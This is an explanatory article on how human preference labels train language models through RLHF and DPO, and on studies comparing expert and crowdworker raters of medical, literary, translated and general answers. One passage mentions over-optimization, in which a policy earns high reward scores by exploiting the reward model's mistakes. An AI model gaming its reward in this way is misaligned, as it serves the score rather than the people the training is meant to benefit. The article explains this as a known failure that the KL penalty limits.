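# Expert and Crowd-Sourced Preference Data: What Comparisons of the Resulting Models Show

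## How preference labels train a model, and who the raters are

Preference data are records of human judgments about which of two answers from a language model is better. Developers collect them after a model has learned to predict text, because a model trained only on prediction reproduces the patterns in its training data, including harmful or useless ones. The best-known method for training a model on these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the early work relied on crowdworkers, who sign up through open online labour pools and need no credentials. Developers now increasingly pay physicians, lawyers, programmers and other specialists instead. Specialists cost more, and developers who hire them assume that better-informed raters produce better models. Testing that assumption requires tracing how raters' judgments affect the finished model.

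Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* justifies asking for comparisons with the intuition that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. That seems right for a poem or a travel plan. It is less obvious for a diagnosis, where someone without medical training may have no idea which of two fluent answers would hurt the patient, and this difficulty is much of the case for using experts.

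### From a label to a policy

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt, two candidate answers, and a label for the better answer. Whoever supplies the label is a rater, whatever their training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such pairs to build InstructGPT. Raters first wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them in a step called supervised fine-tuning, which used a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers per prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs from these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

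The last stage needed no human labels. The policy, the language model that writes the answers, responded to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the responses. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The raters' comparisons affected the policy at this stage only through the reward model's scores.

Those scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

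$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for scores that make the observed labels probable. In practice this means minimizing, on average over all pairs,

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $y_w$ the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over.

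Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen an adult can safely take in a day, and a half-trained reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is $\sigma(0.8)$, about 0.69. If the rater picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks B, the loss is $-\ln 0.31$, or 1.17, and training narrows the gap. The second adjustment is more than twice as strong because the slope of the loss has a magnitude of 0.69, compared with 0.31 when the rater picks A. If ten raters label the pair and seven pick A, the loss over the ten labels is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. If nine pick A, the best gap is about 2.20.

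So the gap between two responses' scores reflects the share of raters who preferred one to the other, and a different set of raters can produce a different share. Random labeling errors pull that share toward an even split. A systematic difference in taste between groups of raters shifts it in one direction, and collecting more labels from the same group does not remove the shift.

The label also leaves out much of what the rater knew. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Anthropic's early raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but training still reduced each mark to a binary choice. The scores have no natural zero either, since adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero at the average score of the answers their raters had written. A pharmacist who sees two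 dangerous answers to the ibuprofen question can choose the less dangerous one, but the Bradley-Terry loss has no term for the judgment that neither should reach a patient.

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Ouyang and colleagues included such a penalty to limit over-optimization, in which the policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

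Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the step that makes it work. The policy that maximizes the objective above has a closed form, $\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's, and the Bradley-Terry loss turns into a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

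$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

DPO uses the same labels as before but trains no separate reward model, so anyone comparing two groups of raters has to inspect the labels or the policy.

### Who the raters are

The terms for different kinds of raters overlap considerably. Slides from a short course by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) contrast crowdworkers (fast, cheap, of variable quality and training) with domain experts such as doctors and lawyers (high quality, expensive, scarce), and list the company Scale AI under crowdworkers. Ouyang and colleagues also hired through Scale AI, as well as the freelancing site Upwork, but their roughly 40 raters were screened contractors, who had to pass a test before labeling. The test measured sensitivity to the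 preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs, and had little to do with subject knowledge.

Other raters are specialists who work for a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters for model developers. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, and that buyers must book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. He also calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process, so outsiders seldom learn what qualifications a specialist had.

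Credentialed experts must meet a stated criterion. In MultiPref, a public dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, an expert is someone with a graduate degree in the relevant domain.

Expert raters usually differ from crowdworkers in more than their credentials. A physician who labels medical answers for a vendor knows more medicine than a crowdworker who labels the same answers between other jobs. She has probably also passed a selection process, had some training in the task and earned more per label, and she may well spend longer on each pair. Any of these could improve her labels, and a developer could arrange several of them without hiring a physician. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, did not need a degree, but they received onboarding, detailed written instructions and access to a shared chat room where the researchers answered questions.

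Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so more carefully selected raters are not necessarily more consistent. This doesn't establish that screening does harm, because agreement also rises when all the raters use the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer.

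### What a fair comparison needs

In a matched comparison, both groups of raters label the same pairs under the same instructions, and researchers then train identical models in the same way on each set of labels. Otherwise, a difference between the models could come from the prompts or the training rather than the raters.

MultiPref supplies the first half of such a study. Two experts and two crowdworkers, from a pool of 227 people, labelled each pair, and the dataset records the time they spent as well as separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *ResponseRank* used the dataset for another purpose and drew one of the four labels at random for each training pair, which mixes expert and crowdworker labels. Public data of this kind is scarce. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers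 collected it.

Even a perfect matched comparison would show only that the choice of rater group matters. To attribute the difference to expert knowledge, a study would also have to give both groups the same pay, time and training for the task, or have the experts label some pairs outside their field. A physician who labels contract law pairs as well as cardiology pairs is presumably contributing care more than medical knowledge.

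A difference between rater groups can appear in the labels, the reward model or the policy, and each has its own measure.

For labels the common measure is inter-rater agreement, often as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each rater labelled at random but picked each answer as often as they actually did. Suppose two raters label 100 pairs. Both pick the first answer on 45 pairs and both pick the second on 30, so $p_o = 0.75$. One rater picked the first answer 55 times and the other 60 times, so $p_e = 0.55 \times 0.60 + 0.45 \times 0.40 = 0.51$ and kappa is $0.24/0.49 \approx 0.49$. If two other raters each pick the first answer 85 times out of 100 and agree on 76 pairs, their raw agreement is slightly higher, but chance alone would give 74.5%, so kappa is only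 0.06. With two options and no lean toward either position, $p_e$ is 0.5, so the 72.6% agreement in the InstructGPT study would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45.

High kappa shows that raters apply a similar standard, but not that the standard is right. Low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that raters were careless, since careful raters who want different amounts of detail will still disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2, and found that response style was one of them.

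Reward models are judged by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose. Accuracy therefore measures agreement with the raters who labelled those pairs. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was 72.4% on the raters who had supplied the training labels and 69.6% on the unseen raters, an advantage of nearly three points within a single pool of contractors. A reward model trained on expert labels has the same advantage on an expert-labelled test, so a small lead there is weak evidence of quality unless the test has answers that someone can check independently.

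The link from reward model to policy is weaker still. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which most questions require a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, all from the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of about the same quality, near the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Some of the top scorers produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the starting policy. But when they used 113 reward models only to pick the best of 16 finished answers, benchmark scores and results correlated at 0.87. Whether a more accurate reward model improves results depends on how the developer uses it.

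*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers part of an explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while training speed also depends on how far apart they are. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, which leaves PPO and similar algorithms with almost no gradient to follow. Razin and colleagues prove that the time to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. Some of their theorems assume a simplified policy, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the same conclusion.

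Other studies also find a weak link between reward model accuracy and policy performance, but they differ on how weak it is. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a weak positive correlation in a synthetic setting, and found that reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation among top models on the first version of RewardBench. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, although these were small models by current standards. Lambert calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in the lecture slides *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

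These studies varied the reward model, not the rater, but they affect how to interpret a comparison of raters. Expert labels could be clearly better without improving the policy, because PPO had already levelled off. If two reward models of equal accuracy can yield different policies, the policies could also differ when neither group's labels are better, so a matched comparison with one training run per group would be weak evidence for either side.

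### What "better" means depends on the rater's role

All of these measures depend on some standard for a good label. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely state their standard, and distinguishes three roles a rater might have.

On the extension account, raters apply the developer's preferences to cases the developer has no time to decide. A good rater reproduces the developer's verdict, and the developer may overrule any label. Coyne classes InstructGPT under this account. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

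On the evidence account, a label gives the developer a reason to believe something. If the label concerns a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, the rater needs relevant knowledge. If it concerns what a community thinks, such as whether a phrase is offensive, a representative sample is usually better than a panel of specialists. Coyne reads Anthropic's early work as using labels as evidence, since the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and filtered out very few of them. That reading is open to dispute, because the researchers said they aimed to test training techniques, which suggests they may not have needed a theory of what the labels meant.

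On the authority account, raters decide because they represent the public, much as a jury or a small legislature does, and not because of their knowledge. Coyne would have representative raters decide whether a model should take a stance on a politically controversial question, even where the underlying facts are clear.

What counts as a flaw in the data depends on the raters' role. Disagreement looks like noise if the raters are all estimating the same dose, but if they represent a population, it is part of what the developer set out to learn, and filtering for high kappa would discard it. Coyne also suspects that vague instructions cause some of the low agreement in the literature, because a rater asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers can't tell whose idea of helpful to apply.

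A pharmacist's degree gives her label more weight on whether the ibuprofen answer is correct, but it gives her no special authority on whether the answer should be brisk or warm, which Coyne mostly leaves to the developer, or on whether the model should discuss a political dispute. Coyne proposes collecting judgments on separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. MultiPref partly does this by collecting separate marks for truthfulness and helpfulness. Most training data still hold only one overall choice per pair, so when the pharmacist prefers an answer that has the right dose and is also short, no one can tell from her label alone which of the two decided her choice.

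## How expert and crowd judgments of the same answers differ

Expert labels can change a model only if experts and crowdworkers disagree. Researchers have tested for disagreement, with varying strictness, by having both groups judge the same general-knowledge answers, translations, literary prose and medical advice. None of these researchers trained a model on the judgments, so their results concern only the labels.

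If crowdworkers want the same things as experts but make more random errors, their preferences will all be closer to an even split than the experts' are, by roughly the same proportion. If the difference is systematic, crowdworkers may instead favor the answer that experts reject, or penalize one kind of flaw as heavily as experts do but hardly notice another.

### Factual errors and length

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested raters on answers with deliberate flaws. They chose 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge, had GPT-4 write the answers, and corrected these by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Some answers were correct. Others contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones, or had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each version came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about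 50, which made twelve settings in all. The major errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

The crowdworkers were 377 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%. They judged 5,280 pairs of answers, and 20 experts judged 200 of the same pairs under the same instructions. Raters could pick either answer or call a tie. "Expert" was defined loosely, as someone with a master's degree or higher, in any subject, from an English-speaking country.

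Wu and Aji converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each setting is a player and each comparison is a game. If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of player A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After the game, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is A's expected score, and $K$ is 32. If the players had equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The order of the games affects the result, so the calculation was repeated 10,000 times in random orders. The formula for $E_A$ is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with 400 Elo points corresponding to a gap of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, between two reward model scores. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 0.64.

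The crowdworkers, when asked to judge only accuracy, rated correct short answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955. That eight-point lead gives the correct answer an expected score of 51%, barely above chance. The experts did distinguish the two kinds of answer, although they also missed some errors.

The ratings for overall quality are closer to an ordinary preference label, and on these the two groups preferred different answers. Crowdworkers rated the long answers with major errors at 1025 and the short, correct ones at 970, which gives the long answers an expected score of 58% against the short ones. Experts rated the same answers at 892 and 1029, which gives the short, correct answers an expected score of 69%.

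Some of the gap between the groups is surely random error. The crowdworkers' overall ratings range only from 921 to 1091, while the experts' range from 832 to 1162, and careless labeling would produce that kind of compression. But random error should also shrink the penalties for brevity and for errors to a similar degree, and it did not. Compared with the long correct answer, experts rated a correct answer of half the length 133 points lower, and crowdworkers rated it 121 points lower. Experts rated a long answer full of major errors 270 points lower, but crowdworkers rated it only 66 points lower. The crowdworkers therefore seem to have given errors much less weight relative to length. The expert figures are rough because each setting appeared in only about 33 expert games, so a rating could easily be off by tens of points. The 270-point gap is probably large enough to withstand that error,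 but the 133-point gap is less secure.

When raters judged helpfulness separately, experts rated the long correct answer at 1208 and the short one at 979, compared with 1045 and 983 among crowdworkers. The long answer's expected score against the short one was therefore 79% among experts and 59% among crowdworkers. Wu and Aji conclude that experts prefer longer answers more strongly, but a group with noisier judgments would show a smaller gap even if its preference were the same. But when judges made a single overall choice, they found that experts were the least biased toward length of all the judges, who included GPT-4 and Claude. It's also debatable whether preferring longer answers is a bias, since a 100-word answer is usually more helpful than a 50-word one.

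Individual labels were very noisy. Cohen's kappa between crowdworkers and experts was 0.08 with ties included, so the two groups agreed on particular pairs barely more often than chance. This alone doesn't show that the crowd's labels were worse, since the experts' kappa with GPT-4 was only 0.09. Experts also tended to favor whichever answer came second, a systematic difference that doesn't make their labels more valuable to developers.

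Wu and Aji title one part of their paper "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", but 40 questions are too few to support such broad advice. It is also unclear whether the experts' degrees mattered, since doubting the ten cups of coffee doesn't require a master's. The experts cost more and spent about two minutes on each pair, while the crowdworkers' interface only required them to wait 20 seconds before answering. The experts' advantage may have come from taking more time, in which case a developer could get some of it by paying crowdworkers to slow down. Having crowdworkers rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately did not help much, because they were as indecisive as before. Coyne's proposal to collect labels on separate dimensions would have the same problem wherever raters don't check the facts.

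### Translation

Wu and Aji took the idea of rating separate dimensions from machine translation, where a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics sorts errors by type. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply that framework to English-to-German and Chinese-to-English output from leading systems in a 2020 translation competition. The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently than crowdworkers did, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals' judgments better than the crowdworkers did.

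If the crowdworkers' ratings differed from the professionals' only by random error, enough ratings should produce the same ranking. A substantially different ranking therefore suggests that the crowdworkers were rewarding something else, perhaps fluency, which a reader can judge without consulting the original. However, the difference in procedure may also have affected the rankings, since the professionals marked individual errors with the whole document in view, whereas the competition's crowdworkers gave overall scores.

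### Literary prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found the sharpest split between expert and lay judgment in fiction, which, unlike a translation, cannot be checked against a source. Its experts were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. They wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. This gave 150 pairs, each with one human-written and one machine-written excerpt.

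For another 90 pairs, the researchers fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. This supervised fine-tuning used no reader preferences.

The MFA writers then served as readers, though never of their own excerpts, alongside 516 general readers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, who had college degrees and were native to the United States or Britain. Three MFA readers and 19 general readers (21 for the fine-tuned texts) judged each pair. Readers did not know which excerpt came from a machine. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt, and in another they chose the excerpt closer in style to an original passage shown to them. They had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or who had a chatbot write their reasons. Both groups answered the same questions about the same pairs, which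 is as closely matched as a comparison can be without training a model, though MFA readers earned $75 or $100 for ten comparisons and general readers earned about $15 an hour.

| Question | AI text | MFA readers: odds ratio | MFA readers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
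| Style | Prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style | Fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. An odds ratio of 0.13 looks as if MFA readers chose the AI text about 12% of the time, and the true share is 27%. The reason lies in how Chakrabarty and colleagues set up their regression. They entered every judgment twice, once for the AI excerpt and once for the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, while the odds of the human excerpt are $(1-p)/p$. The ratio of the two is

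$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2,$$

so the ordinary odds are the square root of the published figure. For MFA readers and prompted text, the unrounded ratio is 0.133, its root is 0.365, and $p$ is $0.365/1.365$, or 0.27. The same conversion turns 1.87 and 5.42 into 0.58 and 0.70, which are the probabilities that the researchers report from their own model. They describe the MFA readers' verdict on prompted text as a "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing. In terms of plain choices, these readers picked the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the machine's.

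That is still a strong preference, and the general readers did not share it. They chose the prompted AI text as the better written in 57% of cases, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 59%. If they had shared the MFA readers' taste but judged carelessly, their figure would lie between 27% and 50%, so at least part of the difference must be systematic. In Bradley-Terry terms, the MFA readers' choices correspond to a score gap of about 1.0 in favor of the human text, and the general readers' to a gap of about 0.3 in favor of the AI text. Reward models that fit the two sets of labels would rank the two texts in opposite orders. It is unclear whether policies trained with those reward models would differ in the same way, because a developer's pairs normally contain two machine-written answers. Researchers have trained reward models on professional writers' edits, but nobody trained one on these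 readers' choices.

The groups also differed over which models write well. MFA readers preferred GPT-4o's excerpts to the human ones 19% of the time and Claude's 43% of the time. General readers preferred GPT-4o's 62% of the time and Claude's 60%. Readers never compared the two models directly, but only the MFA readers' preferences would give a developer reason to rank Claude above GPT-4o.

The judgments also appeared to contain a lot of random error. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. For the quality of prompted text, it was 0.41 among MFA readers and 0.08 among general readers. They had expected low agreement among general readers because they thought the public's tastes in literature were diverse. That may be right, but a kappa of 0.08 would also result if each reader had been guessing most of the time. To distinguish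 the two explanations, researchers would have to show the same readers the same pairs again some weeks later and see whether they repeated their choices.

Adding more readers can make up for low agreement among them. If we treat kappa as a rough measure of one reader's reliability $r$, the standard formula for the reliability of $k$ readers' pooled verdict is $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. This gives about 0.68 for three MFA readers and about 0.62 for nineteen general readers. A large panel of general readers would therefore be nearly as consistent as a small panel of MFA readers, but the two panels would consistently reach different verdicts.

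The most likely reason the groups differ is that they respond differently to cliché. The researchers ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, and it flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts. The higher Pangram rated the likelihood that a text was machine-written, the less MFA readers liked it, while general readers did not mark such text down. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this link among MFA readers, who also complained in their written reasons about overwrought metaphors and excerpts that tell the reader what to conclude. Training in creative writing presumably teaches people to notice these faults.

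Another possible explanation is that the MFA readers recognized the machine prose and marked it down for that reason. They are writers themselves, and the competing excerpts came from their own group. Their preference shifted with the fine-tuned texts, which they chose for quality 58% of the time. That doesn't settle the question, because Pangram flagged only 3% of those texts as machine-written. The writing may have improved, the readers may not have recognized it as machine prose, or both.

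Fine-tuning also brought the two groups' judgments closer together. They were 30 percentage points apart on quality for prompted text and 12 points apart for fine-tuned text. The two sets of pairs are not strictly comparable, because the second covers fewer authors and only one model. Still, the size of the disagreement evidently depends on what the raters are reading, so it can't be treated as a fixed property of the two groups. All three prompted models date from 2024, and MFA readers might judge their successors more favorably, or more harshly for new reasons. With the fine-tuned texts, agreement among MFA readers on quality rose to 0.67, while agreement among general readers rose only to 0.12. The MFA readers' overall verdict was not far from even, but they tended to agree on which pairs the model had won.

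### Medical answers

The case for expert raters seems most obvious in medicine, but the evidence of this kind is thinnest there. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models each answer 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit. Five licensed physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote each one. The physicians' experience since qualifying ranged from less than a year to ten years. The laypeople were about 25 on average, and half were still studying for a bachelor's degree.

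Physicians and laypeople rated the same answers on different criteria. Physicians scored accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, potential harm and whether the advice had the right degree of urgency. Laypeople scored how easy an answer was to understand, how trustworthy it seemed and whether it gave them clear steps to take.

| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Ease of understanding (laypeople) | Clear steps (laypeople) | Trustworthiness (laypeople) |
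|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 4.03 | 3.83 | 4.36 | 3.98 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 4.03 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 3.49 | 4.20 | 3.65 | 3.83 |

Laypeople's ratings for ease of understanding ranked the models in exactly the opposite order from physicians' ratings for accuracy. Among ChatGPT's answers, laypeople tended to find those that physicians rated more accurate and complete harder to follow, with correlations of about -0.37 and -0.38. Afolabi and colleagues nonetheless call the groups generally aligned and say that laypeople rated the models as comparably good. Laypeople's ratings for trustworthiness support the second claim, but their ratings for clear steps do not. The best and worst models were 0.71 points apart on clear steps, a larger gap than the 0.54 points on physicians' accuracy scores.

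Trust followed accuracy only for Gemini's answers, where the correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.12 for Claude's and 0.03 for ChatGPT's. The researchers tested 45 such correlations, and eight were significant at the usual threshold. About two would be expected by chance, so some of the eight are probably real, but no single one deserves much weight.

The two panels' averaged ratings were about equally reliable, at 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the laypeople, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores, though it took ten laypeople to match five physicians. The reversed order on ease of understanding is also too large to be an accident of sampling, at least between ChatGPT and Gemini. But it isn't a disagreement between the groups, because the laypeople didn't rate accuracy and the physicians didn't rate readability. A physician might have agreed that ChatGPT's answers were the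 hardest to read. The study does suggest a danger for ordinary preference pairs, where each rater makes one overall choice. A rater who can judge readability but not accuracy will presumably rely on readability, which in this sample would have favored the model with the least accurate answers.

Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, also compare the standards of experts and patients, but they describe their expert evaluation as simulated, so it can't show how physicians' ratings differ from patients'. The patients' ratings are still evidence of what lay raters reward. The researchers had models either answer medical questions directly or rewrite doctors' answers. No model beat the physicians on knowledge criteria, but patients consistently preferred the rewritten answers for their clarity and emotional tone. The rewrites also stayed close to the doctors' meaning,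 according to a similarity measure that the researchers admit would miss an incorrect dosage. In principle, then, a developer could satisfy both groups by keeping the physician's content and changing the wording.

Physicians care about presentation as well. MedArena is a website where clinicians put their own questions to two models and choose the better answer. In explaining their choices, they cited depth and clarity more often than accuracy, though this may be because both answers were usually accurate enough. MedArena has no lay raters, so it can't be used to compare the two groups directly. Still, clinicians' preference labels evidently reflect more than medical correctness. A reward model trained on them would learn what clinicians like in an answer, including a level of detail that may be more than a patient can use.

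### Whether lay raters speak for users

Crowdworkers' judgments could still be preferable despite these differences. Most people who use a language model are not physicians or novelists, and perhaps the model should suit them. Chakrabarty and colleagues make a similar point, describing their general readers as closer to the book-buying public. They also cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

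The argument for using crowd judgments is strong for literary taste. A reader who enjoys a paragraph that an MFA graduate finds overwrought has not made a mistake, and a developer who wants to please the public should ask the public. But readers agree little with each other. When 57% prefer one text and 43% the other, and kappa is 0.08, a reward model trained on the pooled labels learns the majority's taste and would leave a large minority with prose they like less. If the split reflects real differences in taste, representing users would require learning which readers prefer which kind of writing, and more anonymous labels can't provide that.

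The argument mostly fails for factual questions. The crowdworkers who rated a long answer with major errors above a short correct one either didn't notice the errors or didn't check for them. They would presumably change their labels if someone pointed the errors out, so their ratings don't show a preference for false advice. The ratings are useful for predicting how the public will receive an answer, but a model trained on them would be penalized little for errors. Wu and Aji expect the general public to behave more like their crowdworkers than their experts, and they consider this a safety risk.

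Laypeople, however, are the authority on whether they can understand an answer. A physician's opinion that an answer is clear doesn't help patients who can't follow it. A rater with no medical training is better placed than a cardiologist to report that "cardiac preload" means nothing to her.

All of this depends on lay raters resembling users, which is doubtful. The people who rated answers for Wu and Aji had each completed thousands of paid tasks on Mechanical Turk, and those who rated medical advice for Afolabi and colleagues were mostly young Europeans reading about strangers' symptoms. Someone who has just described her own chest pain to a chatbot has much more reason to read the reply closely, but she may also be readier to believe a reassuring one. The lay ratings in the Afolabi study can't show which effect would be stronger, because the people who posted the questions did not rate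 the answers.

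## Reward models trained on expert and crowd labels for the same answers

Reward models learn only from labels, so disagreement between experts and crowdworkers matters only to the extent that it changes the scores the models give. The size of that change depends on whether the labels differ systematically or through random error. The Bradley-Terry formula gives separate predictions for the two cases, which help in interpreting the few relevant experiments.

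### What label errors do to the scores

Suppose that attentive raters would choose answer A over answer B with probability $p$, and that a slip reverses each label with probability $e$. A label for A can then arise in two ways. Either the rater meant A and didn't slip, or the rater meant B and did. The observed rate is

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, raters pick A 74% of the time. The score gap that best fits the labels falls from $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.20, to $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or 1.05, but A still scores higher. The observed rate $p'$ satisfies $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, so it stays on the same side of one half as $p$ as long as fewer than half the labels flip, and enough labels will recover the right order. For close comparisons, being equally sure of that order takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many when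 $e$ is 0.2, so the choice between better raters and more labels depends partly on price.

| Flipped labels | Strong preference (0.90): observed rate | Gap | Weak preference (0.60): observed rate | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.41 | No limit |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.39 |
| 35% | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

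Flipped labels shrink the reward gap most when the preference is strong. If a fraction $e$ of labels flip, the observed preference rate cannot exceed $1-e$, so the gap cannot exceed $\ln((1-e)/e)$, as the last column shows. If a fifth of the labels flip, a fatal answer and a useless one can each score at most 1.39 below a good answer, even if every attentive rater would prefer the good one.

The compression doesn't matter if the developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers, since only their order counts. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the policy stays closer to where it started. A developer can undo a uniform shrinkage by lowering $\beta$, but that won't restore the lost distinction between fatal and useless.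 *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that replaces human raters with simulated ones, flipped up to 35% of the simulated labels, trained reward models on the results and used them to pick the best of several answers. The paper concluded that such noise may be an important part of how models learn from human preferences.

The derivation unrealistically assumes the same error rate for every pair. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an earlier project on summarizing Reddit posts in which researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats the share of correct labels as depending on the raters' ability and the spread in quality between the answers. In one worked example, doubling either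 one raises the share from 67.5% to 77.8%. A developer can therefore get more accurate labels by hiring more discerning raters or by showing the same raters answers that differ more in quality.

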